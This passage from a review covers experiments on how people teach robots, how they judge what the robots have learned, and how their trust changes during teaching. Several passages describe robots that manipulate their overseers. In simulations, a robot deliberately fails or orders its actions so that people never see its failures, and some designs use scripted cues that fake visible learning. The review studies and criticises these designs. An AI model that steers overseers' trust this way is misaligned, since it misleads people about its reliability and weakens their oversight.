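The ninth teacher correctly believed that Simon had learned all four patterns perfectly, but someone who believes this of every robot would also have been right about Simon. He also didn't rely on Simon's questions alone. When they stopped, he was sceptical and ran many tests of his own. The study was a pilot without statistically significant results, so it can't show how often people misread such gestures. It does show that a question can be informative for the robot without the teacher understanding it.

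### Questions in movements

A robot that asks questions by showing two trajectories doesn't need a code of this kind, because the teacher sees the behaviour. In the first of two online surveys, Habibian and colleagues tested whether people interpret such questions as their model assumes. Fifty people watched videos of the arm task from the simulations, which involved three preferences, about height, a ball and a bowl. The robot chose the most revealing questions it could. After every three questions, viewers rated how well the robot understood each preference, from 1 (completely unsure) to 5 (fully understood).

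In half of the sets, the robot was unsure only about height, and viewers on average rated it as less sure of height than of the ball or the bowl. In the other half, it was unsure about height and the ball, and viewers rated it as less sure of both than of the bowl (p < .001 in both cases).

The ratings for the ball are the best evidence that viewers used the robot's questions. The robot was unsure about height and sure about the bowl in every set, so viewers who assumed that height is hard to learn would have got both right without looking at the questions. Only the robot's certainty about the ball changed, and viewers grouped the ball with the bowl in one case and with height in the other.

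The survey did not include informative or random questions, so it shows only that people can interpret questions chosen to be easy to interpret. Unlike real teachers, the viewers also did not answer the questions themselves.

In the second survey, 50 people compared two ways for the robot to reveal that it was unsure about height and the ball, either by varying both in the same question or by varying one at a time. Habibian and colleagues found no significant difference (p = .66). This is a little surprising under their model, in which two trajectories that agree on a feature suggest that the robot is sure of it. A robot that varies one feature per question shows agreement on the other, so it should look more certain than it is. Perhaps people notice that a feature has varied at all and don't average over the questions, or perhaps a 5-point scale was too coarse to pick up the difference.

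Questions that vary several preferences at once may still be hard to answer. In the studies with a real robot, some participants did not know how to answer when one trajectory stacked the dishes at the wrong height and the other carried them at the right height but failed to stack them. Habibian and colleagues now suspect that a robot should vary one preference at a time when a question is meant to gather information, but can vary several when it is meant to show what the robot has learned.

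### Teaching a real arm

Ten people then taught a real robot arm three tasks: stacking dishes, marking a target and sorting objects onto shelves. They taught each task twice, once with questions chosen only to be informative and once with questions chosen by the combined rule, which also rewards questions for revealing what the robot has learned. After eight questions, they rated the robot on a 7-point scale. They found the combined rule's questions easier to answer, more revealing and better focused on what the robot was unsure about (p < .01 for all three).

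These ratings measure whether teachers felt informed. Habibian and colleagues also measured how far the robot's questions were from the behaviour it finally learned, and this distance shrank over the session under the combined rule. So the teachers had better evidence, but the researchers didn't check what the teachers concluded from it.

The p-values are probably too small as well. The analysis of the ratings has 78 degrees of freedom for error, whereas ten people who each try two robots would normally give nine. The analysis seems to have treated many ratings from the same person as if they came from different people. One pair of survey items was also unreliable. People who agreed that the robot had improved did not consistently disagree that it "kept asking things I thought it already knew".

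The next experiment is more convincing because it tested whether teachers could notice something the robot had not learned. Ten new people taught the arm to sort cups. The arm had to learn which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on and whether to place it at the front or the back. Habibian and colleagues secretly prevented it from learning which cup to pick up, whatever participants answered. After 12 questions, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the robot had learned each preference.

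Participants correctly recognised that the robot using the combined rule had learned the shelf and the position but not the cup. They gave middling ratings on all three to the robot that asked purely informative questions, and the ratings differed significantly between the two robots (p < .001). These participants noticed that the robot hadn't learned what they wanted, even though they had spent the whole session answering its questions and so had some reason to expect that it had.

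Habibian and colleagues describe people in the informative condition as misled. That is a bit strong for a rating in the middle of the scale, which could also mean that people didn't know. A middling rating understates the robot's ability with the shelf and the position, which it had learned, and overstates its ability with the cup. A separate dish-stacking task tested whether such impressions affect when people stop teaching.

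The combined rule exposed the missing preference because the robot's belief about the cup stayed uncertain, so its questions kept varying the cup. A robot can't vary an aspect of the task that it has no feature for. If a dish arm has no feature for fragility, its questions can't show that it is unsure about fragility, and it may seem as certain as an arm that handles wine glasses perfectly.

### Showing the predicted action

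*Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) tested a signal that can expose this kind of gap. Before each of the teacher's demonstrations, the robot indicates what it expects the teacher to do. If the teacher picks up a cup and the robot looks at the wrong shelf, the teacher can see the mistake even if the robot's confidence is high.

In an online experiment, 87 people taught an animated learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the closest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. People first taught without feedback, then taught a learner that moved to the bin it considered most likely, stated its guess and moved more slowly when it was less confident.

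Each participant taught one of three types of learner. One had no initial preference among the possible rules. Another strongly favoured the closest bin but could learn a different rule. The third had no information about shape, so it could never learn the rule for the outer ring.

After teaching, people rated how well the learner understood each rule. Huang and colleagues converted the rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the learner's actual performance:

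$$\text{discrepancy}=\text{teacher's estimate}-\text{learner's performance}$$

Performance here is the average probability that the learner assigns to the correct bin. If a teacher's rating converts to 0.9 and the learner's performance is 0.5, the discrepancy is +0.4, so the teacher overestimates the learner. A negative discrepancy means the teacher underestimates the learner.

Feedback reduced the discrepancy for both rules with the unbiased learner. With the learner that could not perceive shape, feedback reduced the discrepancy for the outer ring, the rule this learner could not master (p < .0001).

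The third learner's final performance, however, was worse when teachers could see its guesses, even though this feedback helped them understand it better. People gave it more examples when they had feedback, and Huang and colleagues explain that they kept trying to teach the outer ring until they realised that the learner would never get it. Feedback improved the biased learner's performance, because people saw which rule it was getting wrong and demonstrated that rule more often, but the researchers report no significant improvement in the accuracy of people's beliefs. How well a robot learns is therefore a poor guide to how well its teacher understands it.

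The discrepancy measure keeps the sign of each error, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. If one teacher is 0.3 too high and another is 0.3 too low, the average is zero. A smaller average shows that teachers as a group are less biased, but individual teachers may still be far off. The measure also treats a rating as a probability, although two people who agree that the learner "understands" a rule may have different success rates in mind. Since the feedback condition always came second, practice may explain part of the improvement. Huang and colleagues kept this order because people who saw the feedback first could have used what it taught them in the other condition. They also gave everyone a practice task beforehand.

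### When the signal is a glance

Huang and colleagues repeated the task with 17 students and a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms. This time the robot indicated its guess only by turning its head towards the bin it expected the student to choose. The researchers did not tell the students what this meant.

Nine of the 17 students realised that the robot's gaze was related to what it believed about the sorting rule. The other eight thought it was watching where the object came from or acknowledging the demonstration, since a look down at the nearest bin resembles a nod. With only 17 students, the share of the wider population who would understand the gaze could be from about 30% to 75%. Almost nobody noticed that the head turned more slowly when the robot was less confident.

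Among the nine who understood, the gaze improved the accuracy of beliefs about the inner ring but not the outer ring. They also demonstrated more objects from the outer ring, and the robot learned better. None of this happened with the other eight. The split came after the fact, so the nine may simply have been more attentive. The study also used only the biased learner, because feedback had helped its performance most online. This was an unfortunate choice for testing beliefs, because it was the only learner for which online feedback had not made beliefs significantly more accurate.

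These results suggest that an added signal helps only if people know what it means. In the online experiment, the learner stated its guess in words, and people could use it. When the silent robot tried to communicate the same kind of guess, about half of its teachers missed it. Simon's gestures worked even less well. Participants also felt better informed when Merker and colleagues' robot named the features it was unsure about. None of these experiments compares spoken signals, gestures and plain trajectories on the same robot, so their ranking remains speculative.

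It may also matter who picks the situation. In Habibian and colleagues' experiments, the robot decides what to show. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the teacher decides which object to pick up and sees the robot's guess about it. A teacher who wants to know what the robot has learned about wine glasses can then pick one up, while a teacher who judges proposals has to wait for the robot to show one.

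### Robots that teach their own policy

In another group of experiments, the robot has a fixed policy and teaches it to the person with chosen examples. This is not interactive robot learning as defined earlier, because nothing the person does changes the robot. The experiments are still useful evidence, because every example is meant to make the robot understandable and researchers can test people thoroughly afterwards.

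The method depends on what each example rules out. Suppose a robot taxi pays 1 for every move and an unknown penalty $m$ for every muddy square. If it makes a detour of two extra moves to avoid one muddy square, $m$ must be at least 2. If it drives through a muddy square elsewhere to save four moves, $m$ is at most 4. In general, the path a robot takes must score at least as well as any alternative:

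$$w\cdot(\mu_{\text{shown}}-\mu_{\text{alternative}})\ge 0$$

Here $w$ holds the robot's weights, and $\mu$ counts what happens along a path, such as moves and muddy squares. Each example rules out some weights. The program keeps an estimate of which weights the person still considers possible, which it can use to choose the next example.

Lee and colleagues developed a version that alternates examples with tests and shows people the right answer when they make a mistake. They reported in 2024 that the regret in people's test answers was 43% lower than with a baseline. Regret here is the gap in score between the path a person predicts and the path the robot would take, using the robot's own weights. The 43% is a relative reduction, so it does not show how well people could predict the robot.

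In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) tried to improve on this method with an idea from mathematics lessons, where students often remember more if they have to explain why a solution is wrong. The study taught 39 people the policies of two simulated robots: a taxi that delivers packages, and a robot that can save energy by riding a skateboard. The displays replaced mud and other familiar things with coloured shapes, so that people could not rely on what they already knew about taxis.

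All participants saw the same examples and the same test maps. One group predicted the robot's path on each test map. A second group also explained their predictions. A third group first saw a wrong path, based on common mistakes in the earlier work, and had to explain and correct the error.

The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in how many paths they predicted correctly or in their regret, either immediately or in a second test 24 to 36 hours later. Nor did they differ in how much they thought they had understood or how taxing they found the lesson. Regret did clearly depend on the robot, and was lower with the taxi, whose costs were easier to tell apart than the skateboarder's.

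The thesis nevertheless suggests that explanations and wrong examples help people remember a policy, because the groups given either one improved between the two tests while the control group got worse. But the differences were not statistically significant, and nine people did not return for the second test. Five of those nine were among the 13 people in the explanation group, whose regret fell the most. The results justify running a larger study before adopting either teaching method.

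Two coders sorted all 363 written explanations by type of reasoning. Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 reasoned mostly about trade-offs, such as whether a detour was worth it. Only two mostly copied what they had seen in earlier examples. The people who reasoned about trade-offs generally predicted the robot best. This supports a common assumption in the formal models, that people watch a robot and work backwards to what it values. It doesn't show that reasoning about trade-offs causes better predictions, because people who already understood the robot would have more to say about its trade-offs.

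### Learning that isn't there

All the robots so far had something real to reveal. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, argue that people also see learning in robots that are not learning at all. They sort teaching studies by "coupling", which is how closely a robot's updates follow the teaching:

| Level | When the robot updates what it has learned |
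|---|---|
| No coupling | Never |
| Singular | Once, usually after the session |
| Iterative | After each episode or milestone |
| Step | Continuously |

Hybrid systems combine several of these. A robot might adjust its grip all the time but revise its overall plan only at night.

Dallas and colleagues selected the 20 works that met their criteria from the 195 cited in Baraka and colleagues' survey. They placed each one on the scale twice, once by when the robot actually updated and once by how the learning would have appeared to the teacher. The two placements differed in several studies.

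The clearest case is a 2014 experiment by Vollmer and colleagues, *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*. According to Dallas and colleagues, the robot's gaze made it seem to be learning throughout the session, although its internal model never changed. People still adapted their demonstrations to the robot. Across this and two similar studies, teachers exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing for robots that could not benefit. Dallas and colleagues call this an illusion of learning. They describe a related illusion of influence, in which teachers decide when and how to give feedback but the feedback has no lasting effect.

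This is serious evidence against the idea that interaction keeps teachers informed. If a scripted glance produces the same impression as real progress, the impression is a poor guide to what the robot has learned. However, Dallas and colleagues inferred how the learning appeared to teachers from each paper's description of its robot, without asking the teachers. The changes people made to their demonstrations are also weaker evidence of what they believed than they may seem. People may adjust to a learner's reactions without having any view about what it will remember, as when a speaker slows down for a listener who looks puzzled.

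The players who trained Sophie also show that such illusions can fade. They tried the object messages and stopped using them when they saw no effect. They could eventually notice this because Sophie kept acting. A robot that only watches and nods doesn't give its teacher that chance.

In the cup-sorting experiment, part of the learning was also missing and nobody told the participants. The robot's questions revealed this because the program computed them from what the robot had learned, so they would have looked different if it had learned about the cups. A scripted gaze looks the same whether or not the robot learns anything. One way to check any signal is therefore to switch off the learning without telling the teacher, then see whether the signal changes and whether the teacher notices.

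False impressions can even help the robot learn. Dallas and colleagues discuss a 2023 experiment by Hou and colleagues in which the robot learned only after the session. In one condition, it moved to a new position between demonstrations, which made it look as if it was learning during the session. People in that condition cared more about giving it varied examples, and it learned better from their demonstrations. A designer interested only in the robot's performance would keep the movement. Dallas and colleagues recommend matching such cues to the real learning process, unless the designer means to distort the teacher's mental model.

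Teachers can also miss real learning, because they see an update only when it changes the robot's behaviour enough. In one hybrid system, a fast process adapted during use and a slow one updated offline. Teachers experienced both as a single loop, which made the robot easier to teach but harder to understand.

### Assumptions that teachers bring with them

Some misunderstandings begin before the robot reacts to the teacher. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of training. One was a cleaning robot that had to avoid vases, and the other was an arm that had to push a box of medication across a table. After each video, people wrote how they would help the robot learn. Because they could not intervene, their 204 answers show what they wanted to do before the robot's reactions could change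 their minds.

Many people wanted to give the robot knowledge. One suggested "give it the ability to map the room", and others wanted to explain where the dirt and the vases were. But the cleaning robot used a form of Q-learning that stores how good each move is from each square, so it couldn't use a map or an explanation. Like the players who sent Sophie hints, these people assumed the learner could use whatever they told it. Hilpert and colleagues also found that some people judged the robot against its own earlier performance while others judged it against the demands of the task, so the same clumsy movement could look like progress to one person and failure to another.

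In some answers, people concluded that the robot had nothing left to learn. Hilpert and colleagues did not compare these judgements with the robot's performance at that stage, so the answers show what people look for in a learner but not whether their judgements were right.

*Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025) addresses this problem. According to Hilpert and colleagues, this line of work traces such mismatches to teachers whose intentions don't fit the way the robot learns. If this is right, showing people more of the robot's behaviour may not be enough, because a teacher who thinks the robot understands hints will keep interpreting its behaviour as a response to hints.

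### From recognising a gap to predicting an action

The experiments measured quite different things:

| Experiment | People | What people stated | What researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | 9 | Percentage of each pattern Simon would recognise | Simon's accuracy on 552 pairs |
| Habibian and colleagues, first survey | 50 | How well the robot understood each of three preferences | Which preferences it was unsure about |
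| Habibian and colleagues, cup sorting | 10 | How well the robot had learned each of three preferences | Which preference it could not learn |
| Huang and colleagues, online | 87 | How well the learner understood each of two rules | Its performance on each rule |
| Narayan | 39 | The path the robot would take on a new map | The robot's best path |

Only the last of these studies had participants predict what the robot would do in a particular new situation, and nobody taught the robot anything in that study. The people who taught a robot gave ratings or percentages instead. A teacher can correctly say that the arm is sure about carrying height without knowing which height it has learned, or whether it would use the same height for a full gravy boat.

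The researchers also named the relevant features in advance. Participants in the first survey knew that height, the ball and the bowl mattered, and only had to say which of them the robot was unsure about. If each preference is either known or unknown, there are only eight possible combinations of the three. In a kitchen, the teacher also has to think of the features, and the one that causes a problem may be one that nobody has listed.

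Teachers' ratings of their own understanding are a poor substitute for testing it. During piloting, Narayan noticed that people often found a test more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. Someone who has just discovered a mistake in their mental model may therefore report understanding the robot less, even though they now understand it better.

Researchers could combine the two kinds of experiment by having people teach a robot and then predict what it will do with objects that neither has used. The choice of objects would matter a lot. If the robot handles 18 out of 20 correctly, a teacher who assumes it is always right will predict 90% of its actions without knowing anything about what it has learned. If the researchers picked 20 objects of which it mishandles ten, the same teacher would predict only half of its actions, and a teacher who knew the robot's weak points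 could do much better.

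## Experiments on how trust changes during teaching

Teachers generally trust a robot more after it succeeds and less after it fails. But trust can also rise after a run of easy successes, or simply because the person is teaching the robot. Most experiments record whether trust went up or down, and very few check whether the robot was reliable enough to justify that trust.

### Trust from one trial to the next

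In *People Dynamically Update Trust When Interactively Teaching Robots* (2023), Vivienne Chi and Bertram Malle of Brown University had 220 people teach a simulated robot for 15 trials. A companion paper, *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), presents their method, in which people teach the robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting.

Chi and Malle measured trust as a momentary feeling, a judgement of how trustworthy the robot was, and an intention to rely on it. These measures can differ, since a teacher may feel better about the robot after one good trial but still not want to give it a new job.

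People's momentary feelings about the robot closely followed its performance. They took into account how the last trial had gone, how hard the current task was and how much the robot had improved overall. Their judgement of its trustworthiness rose more steadily, and rose more for robots that learned faster. They became more willing to rely on the robot for new tasks only if it learned quickly.

This is fairly good evidence that people trust better learners more than worse ones, which Lee and See call resolution. It doesn't show that the level of trust was right. Someone who rates their trust in a fast learner at 6 out of 7 and in a slow learner at 5 has noticed the difference, but may be overestimating both.

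### A robot that forgets

If a robot improves throughout an experiment, trust may rise because the robot is getting better or because people are getting used to it. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by using a robot that gets worse. In *Human Perceptions of Task Load and Trust*, Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues had 40 students teach household objects to a one-armed wheeled robot, over five sessions each. After teaching, the students asked the robot to find objects on a table and point to them.

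Half of the students taught a robot that retrained only on the newest objects and so forgot the earlier ones. The other half taught a robot that stored a separate summary of each object to protect what it had already learned. Both robots found about 50% of the requested objects at first. The robot that forgot then dropped to about 27% and stayed there, while the other stayed near 50%.

Students rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 5. Trust fell after the first session with the forgetful robot but did not change significantly with the other robot. Averaged over all sessions, it was 1.87 for the forgetful robot and 2.83 for the other. The reported p-value seems to have been calculated as if each session involved a different person, which makes it too small. However, the gap is still nearly four standard errors when each student is counted only once, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

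Ayub and colleagues also report that the two groups differed in every session, including the first. The robots were about equally accurate in that session, so accuracy alone can't explain the first-session difference. The students may have noticed something else about the robots, or the groups may have differed from the start.

The students also decided which objects to test. By the fifth session, a robot that remembered only the latest five of 25 objects could score 100% if its teacher tested only those five, but 20% if its teacher tested all 25. Trust in this experiment followed the robot's performance on the teacher's own tests, which is a good guide to competence only if the teacher tests the right objects.

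The group's larger study, *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), involved 60 people, 300 sessions and three learning methods. Average trust across all methods fell from 2.81 in the first session to 2.29 in the fifth, or about 0.6 of a standard deviation. Most of the drop came between the second and third sessions. Ratings of the robot's competence fell from 4.91 to 4.14, while ratings of its warmth barely changed, from 2.93 to 2.71. Teaching felt no more demanding as the sessions went on. These results suggest that people didn't simply get fed up with the robot.

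Chi and Malle's participants, by contrast, came to trust an imperfect robot more. Ayub and colleagues point out that the earlier robot had no physical body and did not use a continual-learning method. A simpler explanation is that Chi and Malle's robot improved. In the experiment with 40 students, trust stayed flat or fell along with accuracy. Four more sessions of teaching did not noticeably raise trust when the robot was not improving.

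### A linear model of trust

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) expressed this pattern as a formula in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*. In their task, a robot clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass off a table. Each time it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick up the object themselves. The person isn't teaching, because stepping in doesn't change how well the robot handles the objects, but the trust model can also apply to teaching.

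Trust is a single number $\theta$ from 1 to 7, and the next value is a linear function of the current one:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\alpha_e\,\theta_t+\beta_e+\text{noise}$$

Here $e$ is the latest outcome, such as the robot lifting a bottle, the robot dropping the glass or the person stepping in. Each outcome has its own coefficients $\alpha_e$ and $\beta_e$. Chen and colleagues estimated them from the ratings of 222 people who watched videos of the robot online and reported their trust after each object.

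Trust rose when the robot succeeded, especially if it had been low, and fell when the robot failed, especially if it had been high. When people stepped in, their trust stayed the same or fell slightly. This can make undertrust persist, since someone who always picks up a glass themselves never finds out whether the robot would have dropped it.

A second part of the model predicts when people step in. The experiment gave points for each outcome:

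| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The person's belief $b$ that the robot will succeed depends on their trust, and their choice depends on the points they expect:

$$b=S(\gamma\theta+\eta),\qquad P(\text{let it try})=S\big(b\,r_{\text{success}}+(1-b)\,r_{\text{failure}}\big)$$

The function $S(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts any number into a probability, and each type of object has its own $\gamma$ and $\eta$. With the glass, the expected score is $3b-9(1-b)=12b-9$, so the person will probably let the robot try only if $b$ is above 0.75. With a bottle, the expected score is never negative, so even a distrustful person will let the robot try at least half the time.

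The evidence that trust improves these predictions is weak. The log-likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts people's choices (closer to zero is better), was −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without it. But the model with trust has at least three more parameters. The Akaike information criterion, a common rule of thumb for comparing models, requires each extra parameter to improve the log-likelihood by at least one, so the gain of 3.03 is barely enough to justify them.

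### Three bottles and a wine glass

The numbers in this example do not come from the experiment. Suppose lifting a bottle changes trust from $\theta$ to $0.8\theta+1.3$, belief about the glass is $S(\theta-3.5)$, and trust starts at 3. The robot lifts three bottles without dropping any.

| Bottles lifted | Trust | Belief that the robot can lift the glass | Chance that the person lets it try |
|---|---|---|---|
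| 0 | 3.00 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 3.70 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 4.26 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 4.71 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

At the start, the person would almost never let the robot touch the glass. After watching it handle three bottles, they probably would. They still have never seen it handle a glass, so the table would be the same for a robot that breaks every glass.

The three bottles should have changed the person's mind only slightly if the robot is either careful and never drops anything, or clumsy and drops one bottle in ten and every glass. A clumsy robot would still lift three bottles in a row with probability $0.9^3\approx 0.73$, so someone who starts with a belief of 0.38 that the robot is careful should end at about 0.45. With the points above, they would let it try the glass only about 3% of the time. If a clumsy robot never drops bottles, the three successes provide no evidence about the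 glass, and the belief should stay at 0.38.

A robot's success at an easy task deserves some extra trust if robots that fail at the hard task also tend to fail at the easy one. The linear model can't represent this judgement because it uses one trust score for all objects, and that score rises after every success. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that separate scores for the robot's different functions could be more accurate. Some people may well make finer distinctions than the model does, but the intervention data don't test this directly.

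The same thing could happen to the teacher who has seen a dish arm put away forty dinner plates but never a bowl.

### Robots that plan around trust

Chen and colleagues used their model to build a robot that accounts for the person's trust when it plans. The robot can't observe trust, so it estimates trust from how often the person steps in, then chooses the order of objects that should earn the most points. They compared this robot with one that ignored trust and went for the most valuable object first.

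The trust-aware robot moved the bottles first and the glass last. In an online experiment with 201 people, participants stepped in for the glass 31% less often than they did with the other robot. In a laboratory experiment with 20 people, they did so 71% less often. The trust-aware robot also earned more points in both experiments. The robot never dropped anything in either experiment, so people who stepped in had no good reason to distrust it.

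Surprisingly, average trust during the task did not differ significantly between the two robots. The change in order may have helped mainly because the robot left the risky object until people trusted it most. If a robot that broke glasses had used the same order, its partners would have been just as likely to let it try.

Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that drops the glass nine times out of ten and can also fail on purpose. It starts with the can to find out how much the person trusts it. If the person doesn't step in, it deliberately drops the bottles so that the person will take over when it reaches for the glass. They also simulated a robot that plans to maximise trust. It reaches for the glass first because people are most likely to step in then, and if they do, they don't see it fail. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this robot averaged −1.65 points, while the first robot, which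 planned for points, averaged −1.36.

These simulations involved no people, and the gap is small. But they show why a designer shouldn't try to maximise trust, since the easiest way to increase it may be to keep people from seeing failures.

Deliberate failure would be a poor solution during teaching because the teacher would spend time correcting something the robot already does well and would form a false idea of its policy. The robot could instead tell the teacher that it is bad at handling glasses, although the arm that Chen's group used could not speak.

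### The order and kind of errors

Chen and colleagues assume that the robot's ability stays the same. When a robot is learning, old evidence goes out of date. For example, a failure in the second trial may have come from a problem the teacher has since corrected. The linear model handles this reasonably well because each outcome's influence fades as new ones arrive.

Suppose, again for illustration, that a failure changes trust to $0.6\theta+0.8$. The robot fails once and succeeds four times, starting from a trust of 3. Trust ends at 4.90 if the failure comes first but only 3.84 if it comes last, even though the robot's overall record is the same.

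*How Do We Perceive Our Trainee Robots?* (Aliasghari et al., 2023) examines how a robot's errors late in training affect its teacher's trust. The researchers first surveyed 173 people about how serious various errors in a cooking task were. Then 138 people taught robots their food preferences online. The robots generally improved but could make an error at the end of training. Even a small error significantly reduced trust, and larger errors reduced it more. Whether the robot looked tidy or untidy made no difference to trust.

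A teacher may be right to react strongly to a late error, because it shows that the robot still makes mistakes after much training. But one error is weak evidence of how often the robot fails. A robot that fails one time in a hundred can happen to fail in the last trial, and the teacher may then trust it much less than it deserves.

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. Chen and colleagues report that Desai and colleagues found much lower trust after early failures than after late ones. The results may differ partly because researchers measure trust differently. Desai proposed using the area under the trust curve, which covers the whole session. In the illustrative example, average trust over the five trials is 3.88 if the failure comes first and 4.31 if it comes last, so the early failure looks worse by this measure. The final level of trust probably matters more for deciding whether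 to let a robot work alone.

In *Oops, I Did It Again* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people worked with a robot that failed repeatedly. Their trust fell less when the robot repeated the same kind of error than when it made different kinds. They may have concluded that the robot had one weakness and was otherwise sound. A teacher might react differently, because a repeated error could mean that their correction didn't work. Participants also gave higher ratings to robots that showed awareness of their failures. Showing awareness justifies extra trust if it means the robot can detect its own errors, but a designer could also script it.

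Average trust curves may hide large differences between people. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* sorts participants into three groups: Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers. A robot that relies on an average model of trust could misjudge many of the people it works with.

### Does teaching itself raise trust?

To test how teaching affects trust, researchers need a comparison group that sees a similar robot without teaching it. In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, Chi and Malle (2024) randomly assigned people to be either interactive teachers or supervisors of a virtual robot that was learning how to behave in a healthcare setting. The supervisors, who oversaw the robot as it learned but did not teach it, were the control group. The experimenters controlled the robot's performance,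 which improved over 15 trials from frequent mistakes to almost none.

The teachers' trust held up better than the supervisors' after the robot's early mistakes. The teachers also came to trust the robot more on additional tasks and gave themselves more credit for its improvement than the supervisors did. These differences held even when the robot learned slowly.

Better performance doesn't explain why teachers trusted the robot more than supervisors did, because the experimenters controlled how well it performed. If both groups faced equally good robots but trusted them differently, at least one group's trust was miscalibrated, though the comparison alone can't show which. The robot ended up nearly flawless, so supervisors may have trusted it too little and teachers about the right amount. Or teachers may have trusted it too much on the additional tasks, where success in training was only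 indirect evidence.

The teachers' belief that they deserved credit for the robot's improvement is more doubtful. If the robot improves on a schedule set by the experimenters, the teacher's skill can't be the cause. The belief resembles the illusion of influence that Dallas and colleagues describe, except that these teachers saw the robot improve while they taught it, which made their belief understandable.

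In the 2023 experiment, people became more willing to rely on the robot for new tasks only if it learned quickly. In the 2024 studies, people who taught the robot trusted it more than people who supervised it, even when it learned slowly. These results are compatible because the 2024 studies compared teachers with supervisors, not fast robots with slow ones. But if teaching raises trust in slow learners, it may make people somewhat less cautious about them than they would otherwise be.

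Tarakli (2026), in a doctoral thesis on teachable robots, varied how much people took part in teaching. Taking a larger part made them more invested in the process, but whether they viewed the robot positively depended strongly on its transparency and behaviour.

People can also come to trust a robot more when it adapts to them. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) compared a robot that did not learn, a robot that learned but didn't adapt, and a robot that did both. The 24 participants tried all three. They trusted the adaptive robot more than either of the others, agreed with it more often and were more willing to rely on it. However, agreement is a good sign of competence only when the task is to satisfy the person's preferences, because a robot that shares someone's priorities can still be wrong about facts, such as which cup is clean.

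### Higher trust and better calibrated trust

Habibian and colleagues list increased trust among the possible benefits of showing teachers what a robot has learned. More trust is helpful if the teacher trusted the robot too little before, but harmful if they already trusted it too much.

Suppose a robot handles 60% of new objects correctly. One teacher expects 40%, and another expects 70%. If a new display raises both estimates by 15 percentage points, the first teacher's error shrinks from 20 points to 5, while the second's grows from 10 to 25. Average trust rises, but the average error stays at 15 points.

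To tell whether trust matches competence, researchers have to measure both on the same scale. None of the trust studies here clearly does so. Ayub and colleagues showed that trust fell when accuracy fell, but they measured trust on a 5-point agreement scale, and nobody knows what trust score a robot with 50% accuracy should get. Chi and Malle's trials show whether trust changes in the right direction. Chen and colleagues describe their robot as calibrating trust, but they measured trust, interventions and points.

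The closest things to a direct measure are the discrepancy score that Huang and colleagues used in 2019 and Chao and colleagues' comparison of teachers' estimates with Simon's accuracy. Both measured what people believed about the robot, which is only part of trust. Researchers could add a question about reliance in the same units. For example, they could ask teachers how many of the next 20 objects the robot would handle correctly and how many they would let it handle alone, then compare both answers with what the robot does.

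### Why engagement helps and how it biases judgement

A robot that learns from people needs teachers who persist through its early mistakes. If they give up after five bad trials, nobody will find out how good the robot could have become, so the resilience that Chi and Malle found in teachers is useful. *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025), which is about children teaching robots in the classroom, also argues for keeping teachers engaged. It says the robot should improve in ways that reflect the child's input, because this strengthens the child's sense of responsibility and keeps them engaged. The method it favours also encourages the child to monitor what the robot is learning.

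*On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues, 2024) found that people spent more time teaching robots that made errors and gave them more detailed feedback. When people could either correct an action or judge it as good or bad, they tended to correct errors and judge successes. Palo Alto University's *How Robot Errors Impact Children's Teaching and Learning* similarly reports that children taught less when their robot made no mistakes.

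People therefore tend to teach in less detail as a robot gets better. This saves effort, but they may then examine the robot least closely when they have to decide whether it is ready. If the last twenty proposals all look fine, the teacher can approve them without testing the robot on anything difficult.

Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, found that people decide whether to instruct or evaluate a robot based on its recent performance, its overall progress, and how much they have come to trust it. Trust therefore affects what evidence a teacher collects. A teacher who trusts the robot too much may stop testing its weak points and so miss the failures that would show the trust was misplaced.

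A teacher who takes credit for the robot's progress may overrate the robot, just as people tend to overrate their own work. The experiments don't establish this, because they didn't test whether the teachers who took the most credit were also the most overconfident. But this possibility is a good reason to let someone else choose the final test cases and to include the wine glasses among them.

Robots may often be supervised by people who didn't teach them anyway. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, expect that as robots spread, more people will correct robots already at work instead of teaching them directly. These people will have neither the teacher's experience of the robot's early mistakes nor the teacher's pride in its progress. The 2024 studies suggest that they will trust the robot less than its teacher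 does, whether or not the teacher's trust is justified.

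## Experiments on when teachers let the robot act alone

Trust ratings don't show whether people would rely on a robot, so some researchers have had people act on their judgement by ending the lesson, following the robot's advice or forecasting whether it will succeed. The results suggest that better information helps people let a competent robot act alone, but they contain little evidence about whether teachers would refuse to let a robot act alone if it had failed to learn.

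### Deploying the dish-stacking arm

The ten people who sorted cups with an arm that couldn't learn about cups also taught an arm to stack dishes. Habibian and colleagues did not limit what this arm could learn. It had to learn where the person wanted the dishes and how high to carry them. Each time it asked a question, the person could stop teaching and deploy it, and the lesson ended after at most twelve questions. Each person taught two arms, one that asked purely informative questions and one that used the combined rule.

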